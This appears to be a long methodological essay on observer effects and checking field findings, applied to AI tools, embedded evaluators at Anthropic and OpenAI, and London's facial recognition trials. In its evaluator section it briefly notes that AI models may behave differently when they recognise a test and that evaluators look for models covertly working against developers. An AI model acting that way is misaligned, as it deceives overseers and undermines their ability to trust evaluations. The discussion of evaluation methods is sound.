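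| Study | What it measured | Observer present | No observer in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Compliance | 78% | 55% |
| *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* | Uses per dispenser per hour | 3.75 | 1.48 |
| Vaisman and colleagues | Uses per hour in the nearest room | 9.86 | 3.98 |
| *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* | Compliance, recorded electronically | 70.6% | 40.3% |
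| Rahe and colleagues | Uses per patient per hour | 3.9 | 2.6 |

These effects are much larger than the five points implied by the systematic review, and hand hygiene may be close to a worst case. Staff know the rule, can follow it in seconds and know that the auditor is scoring them. In the German unit, the amount of liquid staff used each time hardly changed, perhaps because nobody was scoring it. A nurse deciding whether to trust an AI system's advice has no simple way to look good, so the hand hygiene figures should not be used to adjust the results of a study of AI.

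### Learning from a performance

Monahan and Fisher (2010), in *Benefits of “Observer Effects”*, argue that observer effects do not invalidate ethnography. They say that all knowledge is partial, so ethnography is no less objective than other methods, and that what people stage for a researcher often reveals something true about their world. They also describe informants who did questionable things in front of them, which counts against the assumption that people always censor themselves when observed.

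The German study illustrates the second argument, although its methods were quantitative. Staff cleaned their hands more often as soon as the student arrived, so they already knew what to do. Rahe and colleagues infer that more training is unlikely to help. The increase made ordinary compliance look higher than it was, but it also gave a useful clue to why compliance was low.

*Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs* reports from its interviews that when auditors appeared, a nurse would sometimes walk into a room where colleagues were doing their rounds and warn them to wash their hands. An observer who saw this would learn that staff treated the audit as a test to pass together.

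It is harder to work out what people do when they are not performing. *Understanding the drivers of poor infection prevention control (IPC) practices* describes how researchers at four Kenyan health facilities noted moments when they suspected staff of trying to please them, and inferred the opposite behaviour from those moments. But a nurse who always wears gloves looks the same as one who puts them on for a visitor. Without other evidence, such as a box of gloves that was still sealed that morning, a researcher may wrongly conclude that a careful nurse is pretending.

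Monahan and Fisher's other two arguments prove less. The first is that it would be unfair to distrust only ethnographers, since survey respondents also adjust their answers to please researchers, as *Observe Before You Leap* points out. But that doesn't make ethnographic findings more reliable. The second is that informants sometimes misbehave in front of a researcher, which shows that some people do not censor themselves but not how many others do.

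### The direction-of-bias argument

The direction of an observer effect may be predictable even when its size is unknown. If staff behave better when watched, observed failures should count for more and observed good conduct should count for less.

1. Staff know that someone is watching.
2. They know what the observer, or the people who will read the observer's report, would regard as good conduct.
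3. They want to look good by that standard.
4. They can change the conduct in question while the observer is there.
5. Failures are therefore rarer under observation than in ordinary work.
6. A failure that the observer sees therefore counts for more than it otherwise would, and good conduct counts for less.

The last step follows for claims about frequency, but not for every kind of claim. If an observer sees nurses skip a check in 10% of cases, and observation halves the rate, the ordinary rate is 20%. An observer who knows only that observation lowers the rate can still treat 10% as a minimum, apart from sampling error.

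The step is less secure for the claim that a site has a problem at all. Suppose an observer spends one shift in an emergency department to find out whether nurses routinely skip a check on an AI triage tool's advice. The probabilities below are invented, and the likelihood ratios are for the claim that nurses routinely skip the check.

| Situation | Chance of seeing a skipped check if skipping is routine | Chance if it is not | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not seen |
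|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts to the observer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Observation halves both chances | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Careful departments react more | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.58 |
| Staff stage failures | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.25 |

If observation halves the chance of a skipped check in both careless and careful departments, the ratio between those chances is still 3, so a skipped check is no stronger as evidence than before. It becomes stronger only if observation suppresses failures more in careful departments than in careless ones. In both cases, a clean shift loses most of its value as evidence, because its ratio moves from 0.14 to about 0.6. The advice to discount good conduct is therefore more reliable than the advice to give extra weight to failures.

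There is little evidence on whether careful departments react more to being observed, and Wu and colleagues regard the question as open. They cite an earlier study in which the observer effect was larger in hospital units with good hand hygiene. But in their own data, intensive care units had the best compliance under covert observation of the three kinds of location, and the smallest effect.

The first four premises can also fail. Staff usually know about an open observer, as officers did when academics accompanied the London police's facial recognition trials. But they may not know which habits the observer would criticise. If nurses regard skipping the check as normal, they will do it in front of anyone, and what the observer sees needs no correction for the observer's presence. Staff also cannot improve everything at will. The nurses in Thailand could not speed up a slow internet connection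 when a researcher was watching, so there is no reason to think the delays were longer when nobody was.

The third premise fails when staff want to make a tool look bad. Suppose caseworkers fear that a risk score will replace them. While a researcher is present, they might follow an obviously wrong recommendation they would normally override, or describe a rare error as a daily one. Failures would then be more common under observation than in ordinary work, and seeing one would prove little, as the last row of the table shows. A day without failures would be stronger evidence in the tool's favour, because the caseworkers had a reason to produce failures.

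Enthusiasm for a tool can also mislead, though less obviously. Suppose nurses normally ignore a triage tool but follow it when a manager who bought it accompanies the researcher, because they want to look good by the manager's standard rather than a safety officer's. If the tool is wrong about a patient that day, the researcher will see a delay that would not have happened on an ordinary shift.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated, in informal Slack polls, that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated that the company's overall rate of progress had only about doubled. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally faster.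 Employees who answer such a poll among colleagues may also have reasons to sound enthusiastic, though METR did not accuse anyone of performing.

A researcher who relies on the direction-of-bias argument should therefore find out what staff had to gain, for example by asking who invited the observer, who will read the results, and whether jobs or budgets depend on those results. If groups have opposite interests, such as the managers who bought a tool and the union that opposes it, a failure that both describe is more credible than one that only the union reports.

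### Long stays, hidden records and logs

Ethnographers usually rely on time to reduce the effect of being observed, since few people can keep up a performance for months while doing a demanding job. In the Kenyan study, the researchers found that people soon relaxed, and later asked staff why they had behaved in certain ways. But the researchers could only assume that the relaxed behaviour was natural, because they had no record of what happened when they were away.

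*Navigating Ambiguity and Uncertainty in End-of-Life Care Research Practice* describes six months of fieldwork with each of several research groups. At the end, the ethnographer asked participants about his influence, and none reported changing their behaviour because of him. One participant said he was occasionally a little more aware of what he was saying. Such answers are weak evidence, because people who changed their behaviour to please an observer might also tell the observer that they had not.

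The hand hygiene studies show that the effect of being observed fades soon after an auditor leaves, but they do not show whether it fades when an observer stays for a long time. An auditor who scores people for an hour is also very different from a researcher who has eaten lunch with them for months. By then, the researcher may share the group's assumptions and no longer notice what was surprising in the first week. Early field notes and a visit from a colleague who has never seen the site are partial safeguards.

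Covert observation removes people's reaction to being observed only while it stays secret. In the study of audit programmes, some hospitals used students as auditors, and staff recognised them after about a month. Staff who do not know about a study also cannot refuse to take part, which is a serious objection when the study is about their own mistakes.

Automatic records can continue after an observer leaves. *Observe Before You Leap* cites a study in which researchers hid a motion sensor in a bar of soap and detected 35% more handwashing when an observer was present. AI systems often keep logs that a researcher can use to check for an observer effect, by comparing observed shifts with similar unobserved ones.

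Suppose nurses override the triage tool in 48 of 400 cases (12%) while a researcher is present, and in 240 of 4,000 cases (6%) on matching shifts without one. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 9 percentage points. The researcher should take the usual override rate from the log and use the field notes to explain why nurses override the tool. The nurses evidently behaved differently when observed, so the researcher should also ask whether their reasons were different.

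This comparison works only for conduct that the system records. A dispenser counts each use but not the times someone should have used it and didn't, and the triage log would not record two nurses agreeing to ignore an alert. Staff may also react to the log itself. If managers review every override, nurses may accept bad advice on all shifts, and the figures for observed and unobserved shifts will then match because both are distorted.

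*Observation and Institutional Ethnography* notes that traditional ethnographers often use interviews to confirm what they saw. But staff who have a reason to perform for an observer can mislead an interviewer in the same way, so a record made for another purpose, such as a pharmacy invoice or a maintenance request, is often a better check.

### Observers inside AI companies

In 2026, two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their organizations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. This resembles participant observation, though the companies do not call it ethnography. Unlike most ethnographers, the evaluators also run tests and arrive with specific questions about risk.

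Anthropic announced the closest access in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

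METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. If METR considers the redactions excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. Other evaluators have weaker rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

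OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo looks for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, METR studies OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce reviews the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training.

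*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length. The terms differ most clearly from Anthropic's in what assessors can learn from staff.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves the contacts in advance |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports, but statements by staff need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
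| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Public comment on redactions | METR can call them excessive | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

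Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the harshest criticism, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It points out that OpenAI often also approves the members of the assessors' teams. For an observer, these limits are a problem of selection as well as access. Reassuring interviews are weak evidence if the company chose the contacts, as is a site visit that finds no problems if the supplier recommended the site.

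Employees may also say less because of who else is listening. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals give other employees a reason to be careful. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that labs and evaluators were discussing measures that included having lab employees watch the embedded teams as they worked. This could make it hard for employees to speak to evaluators in private.

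AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a model's good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence. METR raised this concern in its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

Closer access tends to make an evaluator more dependent on the company that grants it. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas an AI company can choose and dismiss its evaluators. Monahan and Fisher, writing about access to secretive organisations, note that researchers have to keep negotiating access and that powerful people may be more likely to refuse it. An evaluator who hopes to return therefore has a reason to avoid offending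 the company.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, although it says pooled or government funding would be better.

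Evaluators who depend on a company can still criticize it. In a separate assessment published in November, METR drew on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster.

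An outside reader therefore has METR's judgement of the evidence but not the evidence itself. METR's criticism of the risk report deserves some extra trust under the direction-of-bias argument, because it criticises the company that granted the access. The argument applies less clearly to the finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and investors might have welcomed the news.

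## What it means to replicate an ethnographic finding

Readers of ethnographies, like outsiders who read METR's criticism of Anthropic, often cannot see the evidence, because many ethnographers keep their notes private and disguise the people and places they studied. When laboratory scientists doubt a result, someone else usually tries to replicate it by following the same procedure and seeing whether the result recurs. But an ethnographer's procedure includes months of getting to know particular people, which nobody else can repeat exactly.

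People who ask whether a field finding "replicates" may mean any of five checks. Suppose an observer reports that nurses in an emergency department delayed a patient because an AI triage tool gave no alert.

| Check | In the triage case | Doubt it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the study at the same site | Another observer spends the next month in the department, with the same version of the tool | The scene was a coincidence, or only one observer would have seen it that way |
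| Revisiting the site later | An observer returns after two years | The finding is out of date |
| Studying a comparable site | An observer goes to another hospital with the same tool | The finding depends on something peculiar to one department |
| Reanalysing the notes | Other analysts read the notes without seeing the conclusions | The notes do not support the interpretation |
| Verifying particular facts | Someone compares the report with the alert log and treatment times | The events did not happen as the observer described them |

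A finding can pass one check and fail another. The log may show that the tool gave no alert and that the patient waited 40 minutes, but it cannot show why the nurses waited. Analysts who agree about the notes may all be wrong if the observer forgot to write down that two nurses were off sick. If nothing similar happens at another hospital, the report may still be true of the first hospital.

### Why an exact repeat is rarely possible

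A second observer in the emergency department would meet different patients and probably some different nurses. Staff who had read the first report might have changed their habits because of it. The same nurses might also tell a different observer different things.

The finding can still be checked. A repeat study has to reproduce only the conditions the claim depends on. If the claim is that nurses wait when the tool is silent and no senior doctor is nearby, a second observer can test it with other nurses and other patients. But the original author has to state those conditions, or any failure to find the delay again can be blamed on some difference between the visits.

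Past events also leave traces. A historian cannot rerun a war but can compare a general's memoirs with the orders the general signed. If the triage report is accurate, the hospital's records should include a patient who was treated late and had no alert.

Suppose a safety officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the tool caused delays in this department. A second observer would have a 90% chance of seeing a similar delay if it did and a 10% chance if it did not. If the observer sees no such delay, the odds become 0.1 to 0.9, and the officer's belief falls to 10%. A failed repeat would be less informative if the site had changed.

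Now suppose the supplier has updated the tool, with a 50% chance of having removed the cause. Even if the old version did cause delays, the chance of seeing one is now

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the old version caused delays, the chance of seeing none is also 0.5, compared with 0.9 if the tool never caused them. The probability that the old version caused delays therefore falls only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. When a supplier cites a visit that found no delays after an update, that visit is evidence about the new version but much weaker evidence against the old report.

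### Burawoy's return to a factory

The sociologist Michael Burawoy proposed a way to interpret such differences in *Revisits* (2003), an essay that Di Virgilio, Elbert and colleagues (2010) abridged in Spanish as *Revisitas*. In a "focused revisit", an ethnographer returns to a site that someone has already studied and compares the two accounts. Burawoy did this himself in 1974 and 1975, when he worked as a machine operator in a factory where another sociologist, Donald Roy, had done the same job 30 years earlier.

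Roy had described authoritarian managers and cooperation among workers. Burawoy found that managers had relaxed their control, while machine operators and auxiliary workers had become hostile to each other. He considered four explanations.

- **The observer's relation to the people.** Roy was an experienced factory worker whom the others accepted as one of their own, and Burawoy was an English doctoral student. Burawoy rejected this explanation because both men had seen workers of all backgrounds share the same experience.
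- **The observer's theory.** Burawoy was a Marxist and Roy was not. But when Burawoy applied his own theory to Roy's account, the old factory still looked coercive.
- **Processes inside the site.** Roy had noticed that managers alternated between enforcing rules and relaxing them, so the two men might have arrived at different points in the cycle. Burawoy saw the same cycles, however, and also found entirely new rules.
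- **Forces outside the site.** A large corporation had bought the factory and sheltered it from competition, and American labour relations had changed since the war. Burawoy settled on this explanation.

He later criticised himself for treating those outside forces as permanent, since global competition and the Reagan government's attack on unions soon destroyed the arrangement he had described. Roy was not persuaded by the analysis and thought the two accounts simply reflected different ways of experiencing life as a worker.

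When two studies of an AI system disagree, the four explanations are a list of things to rule out. If the first observer saw nurses waiting for the triage tool and the second doesn't, the nurses may be hiding the habit from someone they trust less, or the second observer may be looking for something else. The department may also have more staff in summer than in winter, or the supplier may have changed the software. A seasonal change or a software update doesn't undermine the original finding, but a difference between the observers is a reason to re-examine both reports.

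Burawoy extended the idea to other kinds of revisit. In a rolling revisit, an ethnographer treats each day in the field as a return that can correct the last. In a punctuated revisit, the same researcher returns at intervals of several years. A heuristic revisit uses an earlier study, not necessarily of the same place, to frame the new one. An archaeological revisit reconstructs what a site was like before the fieldwork, and in a valedictory revisit the researcher takes the results back to the people studied and records their reactions. Rolling revisits are the most practical for AI because they need no second grant and let the ethnographer catch an error before a manager acts on it. But because the same person does the research throughout, they do not remove doubts about the researcher.

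In *The Lifespan of Ethnographic Reports*, the anthropologist Moshe Shokeid (2023) notes that only a minority of ethnographers get to revisit their sites. His own three sites had changed dramatically over 20 to 30 years.

### Samoa and Philadelphia

In the most famous revisit, Derek Freeman tried to refute Margaret Mead's *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), which described a relaxed adolescence with free sexual relations. Freeman, who did fieldwork in Samoa at intervals from 1940 to 1981, argued in 1983 that Samoans were competitive and punitive and prized virginity. According to Di Virgilio and colleagues' summary, he charged that Mead never mastered the language, lived with expatriates, spent only three of her nine months on the fieldwork, and believed teenagers who later said they had been teasing her. He also accused her of defending the theory of her supervisor, Franz Boas, that culture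 matters more than biology.

Freeman's contradictory findings did not by themselves show that Mead was wrong. He worked mainly on a different island, decades later, and as an older man he heard different things than girls had told Mead when she was 23. Lowell Holmes restudied Mead's village in 1954 and disagreed with her on several points, but he thought her account was largely sound.

Mead had kept her field notes, which allowed a better check after her death. Martin Orans read them for *Not Even Wrong* (1996) and found little support for the story that teenagers had hoaxed her. He also concluded that her main claims were too vague for any evidence to refute. A field report that describes nurses as "over-reliant" on a tool has the same defect unless its author explains what nurses would do if they relied on it appropriately.

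Alice Goffman's *On the Run* (2014) describes young black men in Philadelphia trying to avoid arrest. Goffman disguised the neighbourhood and destroyed her notes so that no court could demand them. The law professor Steven Lubet doubted her report that police checked the names of hospital visitors to find wanted men, and people he consulted in the city told him there was no such practice. Their denials count against the claim that the practice was routine, but much less against the claim that officers did it on the night she described. An arrest record from that night would have been better evidence than either side's general knowledge.

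The journalist Jesse Singal then located some of the people in Goffman's book and concluded that it was mostly accurate. So a checker could verify parts of her account without her notes or cooperation, although nobody could reanalyse the notes as Orans had reanalysed Mead's. His success also shows that pseudonyms protect people less than they may expect.

### How far separate analysts agree

Reanalysis is useful only if competent people who read the same material tend to reach similar conclusions. Researchers usually start by labeling passages of text, which is called coding, and then group the labels into broader themes.

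In *Different Researchers, Different Results?*, Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues (2023) had 65 students and seven researchers, mostly in pairs, code material about computer security advice. Some coded short survey answers listing pieces of advice, and others coded interviews about why people trust advice and whether it is effective and realistic. Each group agreed on a shared list of codes, which its members then applied separately.

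A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each apply the code "distrust of the tool" to 30 of 100 passages. They would agree on 58% of the passages by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement.

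Median agreement in the study was 0.70 for survey answers but only 0.41 for interviews, where it ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. The researchers' scores were in a similar range to the students'. Part of the disagreement was about where a relevant passage began and ended, which matters little to a decision-maker.

The groups also drew maps of their main conclusions from the interviews. All three pairs of researchers covered effectiveness, realism and trust, and most of the students did too. But the research questions had already named these topics, so their agreement is weak evidence that analysts independently find the same themes. The maps varied much more in their 27 narrower concepts. On average, 35% of the concepts in a group's map had not been in any member's first list of codes, so working together changed what the analysts found.

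*On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research* (Lakens, 2026) describes an experiment in which Armstrong and colleagues had six researchers analyse the same focus group transcript. The researchers agreed closely on the basic themes but organised and interpreted them differently. Armstrong and colleagues saw the differences as a sign of subjectivity, whereas Lakens thinks they were mainly differences in level of detail that better instructions would reduce. Which interpretation matters more depends on the decision being made. If one analyst blames a delay on the tool and another blames staffing, a hospital cannot treat the difference as a detail, even if both list "delay" as a theme.

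Two teams recruited by Makel and colleagues in 2025 also found largely similar themes in researchers' written answers about questionable research practices. However, the teams had similar backgrounds, so they may have shared blind spots. Lakens also cites Campbell and colleagues, whose coders agreed on 54% of interview codes at first and on 96% after discussion. Discussion resolved most disagreements, but the 96% is not evidence of independent agreement, because a junior coder may have given way. Researchers should also report the figure from before the discussion.

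Quantitative analysts disagree too. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and collaborators, 2026) reports 504 reanalyses by 457 analysts of data from 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses produced an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% came within 0.20. About 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. In only 34 of the 100 studies did all the analysts support the original claim. These percentages measure something different from kappa, so comparing the two cannot show whether qualitative or quantitative research is more reliable. But a decision-maker who rejects field notes because analysts might disagree about them would have to distrust many statistics for the same reason.

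Researchers can now easily get a second reading from a language model. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) describes a test in which GPT 5.2 coded 23 interview transcripts twice. Its counts of how often a topic came up matched exactly in 83–87% of the transcripts. This measures the model's consistency, but a model can make the same mistake twice.

The model also found discussion of consent procedures in 15 transcripts, the same number as the original researcher. But the model had only 23 of the original 30 interviews, so the shares were 65% and 50%. Unless the seven missing interviews rarely mentioned consent, the model applied the code more generously than the researcher did. Comparing the two sets of coded passages would show this difference, which matching totals can hide.

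The studies of qualitative coding all used interviews, focus groups or written answers. Field notes are harder to reanalyse because the observer has already chosen what to record. If two analysts agree about the notes, that supports their reading but doesn't show that the notes are complete.

### Publishing notes and naming sites

In *Ethnography, Data Transparency, and the Information Age*, Murphy, Jerolmack and Smith (2021) argue that ethnographers' conventions increasingly differ from what other researchers expect. Many ethnographers still reconstruct quotations from memory, conceal identities and keep their notes private. According to the commentary *Archive Ethnography*, Murphy and colleagues want more transparency so that others can reanalyse the data, but do not expect anyone to replicate the fieldwork.

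Evidence from quantitative research suggests that sharing materials helps others reproduce a finding. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to reproduce the numbers in a study of immigration and social policy. Teams that received the original computer code confirmed 95.7% of the results, judged by their direction and statistical significance, and matched 76.9% of the numbers to two decimal places. Teams that had only a description confirmed 89.3% and matched 48.1%. Field notes have no equivalent of computer code that anyone can rerun, but a list of the codes applied to them, with definitions and examples, also leaves less to guesswork.

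The main objection to publishing field notes is that it can hurt participants. A nurse who admits to ignoring alerts could face discipline if the hospital recognises her. Replacing her name may not protect her if only four nurses work at night. Fear of exposure can also make staff less candid, in which case the published notes would be easier to check but less informative.

Consent to share transcripts solves only part of the problem. In the interview study that GPT 5.2 recoded, 28 of the 30 participants agreed to share theirs, but they were researchers and data curators talking about data practices. Lakens favours sharing where possible, but once interviewed researchers who thought their own work had no value, continued to receive funding for it, and would not have wanted this made public. Staff who describe their own mistakes with an AI system are more like the researchers Lakens interviewed.

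If an author removes details about a site to protect staff, the finding becomes less transferable as well as harder to verify. A manager who does not know a clinic's size, lighting or internet speed cannot judge whether its problems will occur elsewhere.

A sensible compromise is to give an independent checker confidential access to the site's name, the notes and the relevant records, and to publish only what the checker confirmed. The checker should not work for the employer, because staff have most reason to fear being exposed to their employer. The method of checking also has to suit the type of statement. The Center for Ethnography's *Reanalysis, collaboration, data transparency and sharing, and online communities* explains that qualitative researchers treat participants' accounts as evidence of how people understand their experience, not automatically as fact. A checker can confirm from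 a log that an alert was late, but needs notes or another interview to confirm that a nurse felt the tool had undermined her.

### Withdrawn models and closed companies

AI makes several of these checks harder. A supplier may withdraw a model before a second observer arrives, as OpenAI did with the version of ChatGPT that produced most of the 19 chatbot logs. Nobody can then repeat the study under the original conditions, and a comparable site helps only if it still uses the old version. But the notes and logs can outlast the model if someone has kept them.

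A supplier could also archive the old version and let an evaluator run the original inputs through it. For the triage tool, this would show whether the old version gave no alert about a patient. Only fieldwork or an experiment could show what the nurse would have done if it had given one.

Companies control access to many of the most important sites. Rheams (2024) studied an AI assistant at the software company Atlassian while employed on the team building it. A colleague could repeat much of that research, but an outsider would need the company's permission. Being an employee also caused problems, because customer service workers saw AI as a threat to their jobs and Rheams was advising senior leaders. Confidentiality agreements can also prevent a researcher from naming the company or quoting its documents, so readers have to trust someone the company chose to admit.

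### Ethnographic audit trails

Yung-Hsuan Wu proposes a partial remedy in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024). Software teams already keep audit trails, dated logs of changes to code and data, but these rarely explain why developers made a change or what else they considered. Wu suggests that an ethnographer inside the lab keep a parallel record of these decisions, called an ethnographic audit trail.

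He does not lay down a fixed protocol, but his proposal and his own fieldwork imply the following steps.

1. A social researcher or ethicist, not one of the developers, joins the lab and gains access to its staff and technical work.
2. The researcher attends meetings, follows particular pieces of work from start to finish, and keeps observations separate from reflections.
3. For each important design choice, the researcher records in date order what the developers decided, which alternatives they rejected, and who influenced them.
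4. Interviews with developers clarify facts and test the researcher's interpretations.
5. The researcher periodically presents findings to the developers, which may lead them to notice ethical questions earlier.
6. Auditors use the trail alongside the automatic logs to assess whether the lab followed its stated principles.

Wu developed the idea while studying an AI lab in Belgrade from October to December 2023. The lab belonged to a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports diplomats and was building a system to summarise international conferences. A linguist advised the developers to treat conversations as questions and answers, and a debater taught them to divide each answer into key points and supporting facts. Their advice shaped the system's standard for a good summary.

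The system also included a chatbot that searched conference transcripts for relevant passages. Because it retrieved passages without their context, the lab's manager worried that it could present a politician's personal opinion as a country's official position. The lab added a button that let users see the source passages. The manager treated this as a matter of performance, but Wu argues that it was also an ethical decision, since a wrong answer could mislead users.

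An auditor could use an ethnographic audit trail to check when the manager raised the problem, which solutions the team considered, and whether the team released the chatbot before fixing the problem. If a company claimed to have assessed a risk before release, the auditor could look for a dated discussion and a matching change in the code. An interview a year later would be weaker evidence, because developers may forget the options they rejected or describe the process as more orderly than it was.

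The trail also needs checking. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation and wrote instructions for the summarising system, although he states that his research was academically independent. He could not publish the technical material, so readers cannot compare his account with the code. He found that programming skill earned him more trust and access, which suggests that the people best placed to keep a trail may also be the most involved in the work. Nor can an ethnographer record the background to every line of code, and Wu leaves open how to decide which changes matter.

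Wu acknowledged in 2024 that the method had "yet to be tested", and nobody appears to have published a trail since. The workshop paper *Through the Praxis Lens* cites the idea as one way to study developers from the inside but does not report using it. The METR employees inside Anthropic have much of the access a trail would require, though their task is to assess risk, not to document how developers make decisions.

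### What a field report must contain

Keele University's *Reproducibility & replication* advises qualitative researchers to aim for auditability, which means giving enough detail for someone else to trace the reasoning behind a finding. A decision-maker can check a field report on an AI system only if it contains:

- the main claim, the conditions it depends on, and what evidence would count against it
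- the dates of the fieldwork, the model version and settings, and the local rules for using the system
- how the author chose the site, people and episodes
- which statements rest on direct observation, which on what staff said, and which on the author's interpretation
- times and record references for key events, in a confidential annex if necessary
- how the author coded the notes, whether anyone else analysed them, and where they disagreed before discussion
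- where the notes and logs are, how long they will remain there, and who may inspect them
- who paid for the research, who granted access, and what they could remove from the report

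## When field findings and metrics disagree

A field report can contain everything on this list and still appear to contradict the figures a manager already has. For example, an observer might see nurses working around an AI tool on most shifts while the tool's measured error rate stays well below the limit. Both findings can be correct, so people should first check whether they really conflict. Instead, people tend to argue about whether observation or measurement is better evidence.

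### Diagnosing a conflict

Four questions sort out most cases.

1. Do the field finding and the metric measure the same thing? An error rate describes the software. An account of how staff respond to errors describes the people using it, and bad responses can go with a low error rate.
2. Do they use the same denominator? Ten errors are 10% of 100 alerts but 0.01% of 100,000 people scanned.
3. Do they describe the same conditions? The software version, the settings, the staff or the place may differ.
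4. Could either have detected what the other reports? A metric that would look good whether or not a problem exists is no evidence against the problem.

The answer to the fourth question depends on the likelihood ratio, which is why a pass on the triage benchmark was such weak evidence against the one scene the observer saw. Observers can miss errors too. A researcher who watches 200 cases and sees none has hardly any evidence against a metric showing an error rate of one in 10,000.

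If all four answers are yes, the field finding, the metric, or both are wrong or misleading by chance, and somebody has to recheck the field notes and recount the data. In each of the following cases, at least one answer is no.

### Forty-two alerts in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a database of people the police are looking for. The software gives each pair of images a similarity score between 0 and 1, and alerts officers when the score reaches a cut-off. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, tested the technology ten times during real policing operations between 2016 and February 2019.

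*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six tests, at Stratford, Soho and Romford. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, watched all six from beginning to end, sitting with officers in the control room, joining the teams on the street, and attending briefings before and after. Daragh Murray, a legal scholar, led the analysis of whether the tests complied with human rights law. A research council paid for their work.

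The system produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before street teams were ready and one that repeated an earlier match, which left 42. Officers judged 16 of these not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases. They lost four people, usually in a crowd, and checked the identity of 22. The software had misidentified 14 of them and correctly identified the other eight.

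Davies (2019) reported for ABC News that 81% of the suspects the software flagged were innocent. This figure counts 34 of the 42 alerts as errors, although nobody checked 20 of those 34. Fussey and Murray were more careful and described eight matches as "verifiably correct". The share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 19%, if all 20 unchecked alerts were wrong, to 67%, if all 20 were right. It is probably much nearer to 19%, because officers rejected some matches for obvious reasons, such as the person being the wrong sex.

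Treating the 42 alerts as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 33% for the share that officers could confirm as correct. That interval is probably too narrow, because alerts on the same day share a crowd, a watchlist and a camera position. None of the five people officers checked at Stratford was a correct match, compared with six of the 13 at Romford.

### One in five and one in a thousand

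The Met calculated a much lower error rate of roughly one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition*. The Met counted false alerts as a share of all the faces the cameras processed, whereas Fussey and Murray's 19% is a share of alerts. The following figures all describe the same trials.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
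| How many alerts did officers reject? | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| How many alerts did a check prove wrong? | 14 of 42 | 33% |
| How many completed checks proved the alert wrong? | 14 of 22 | 64% |
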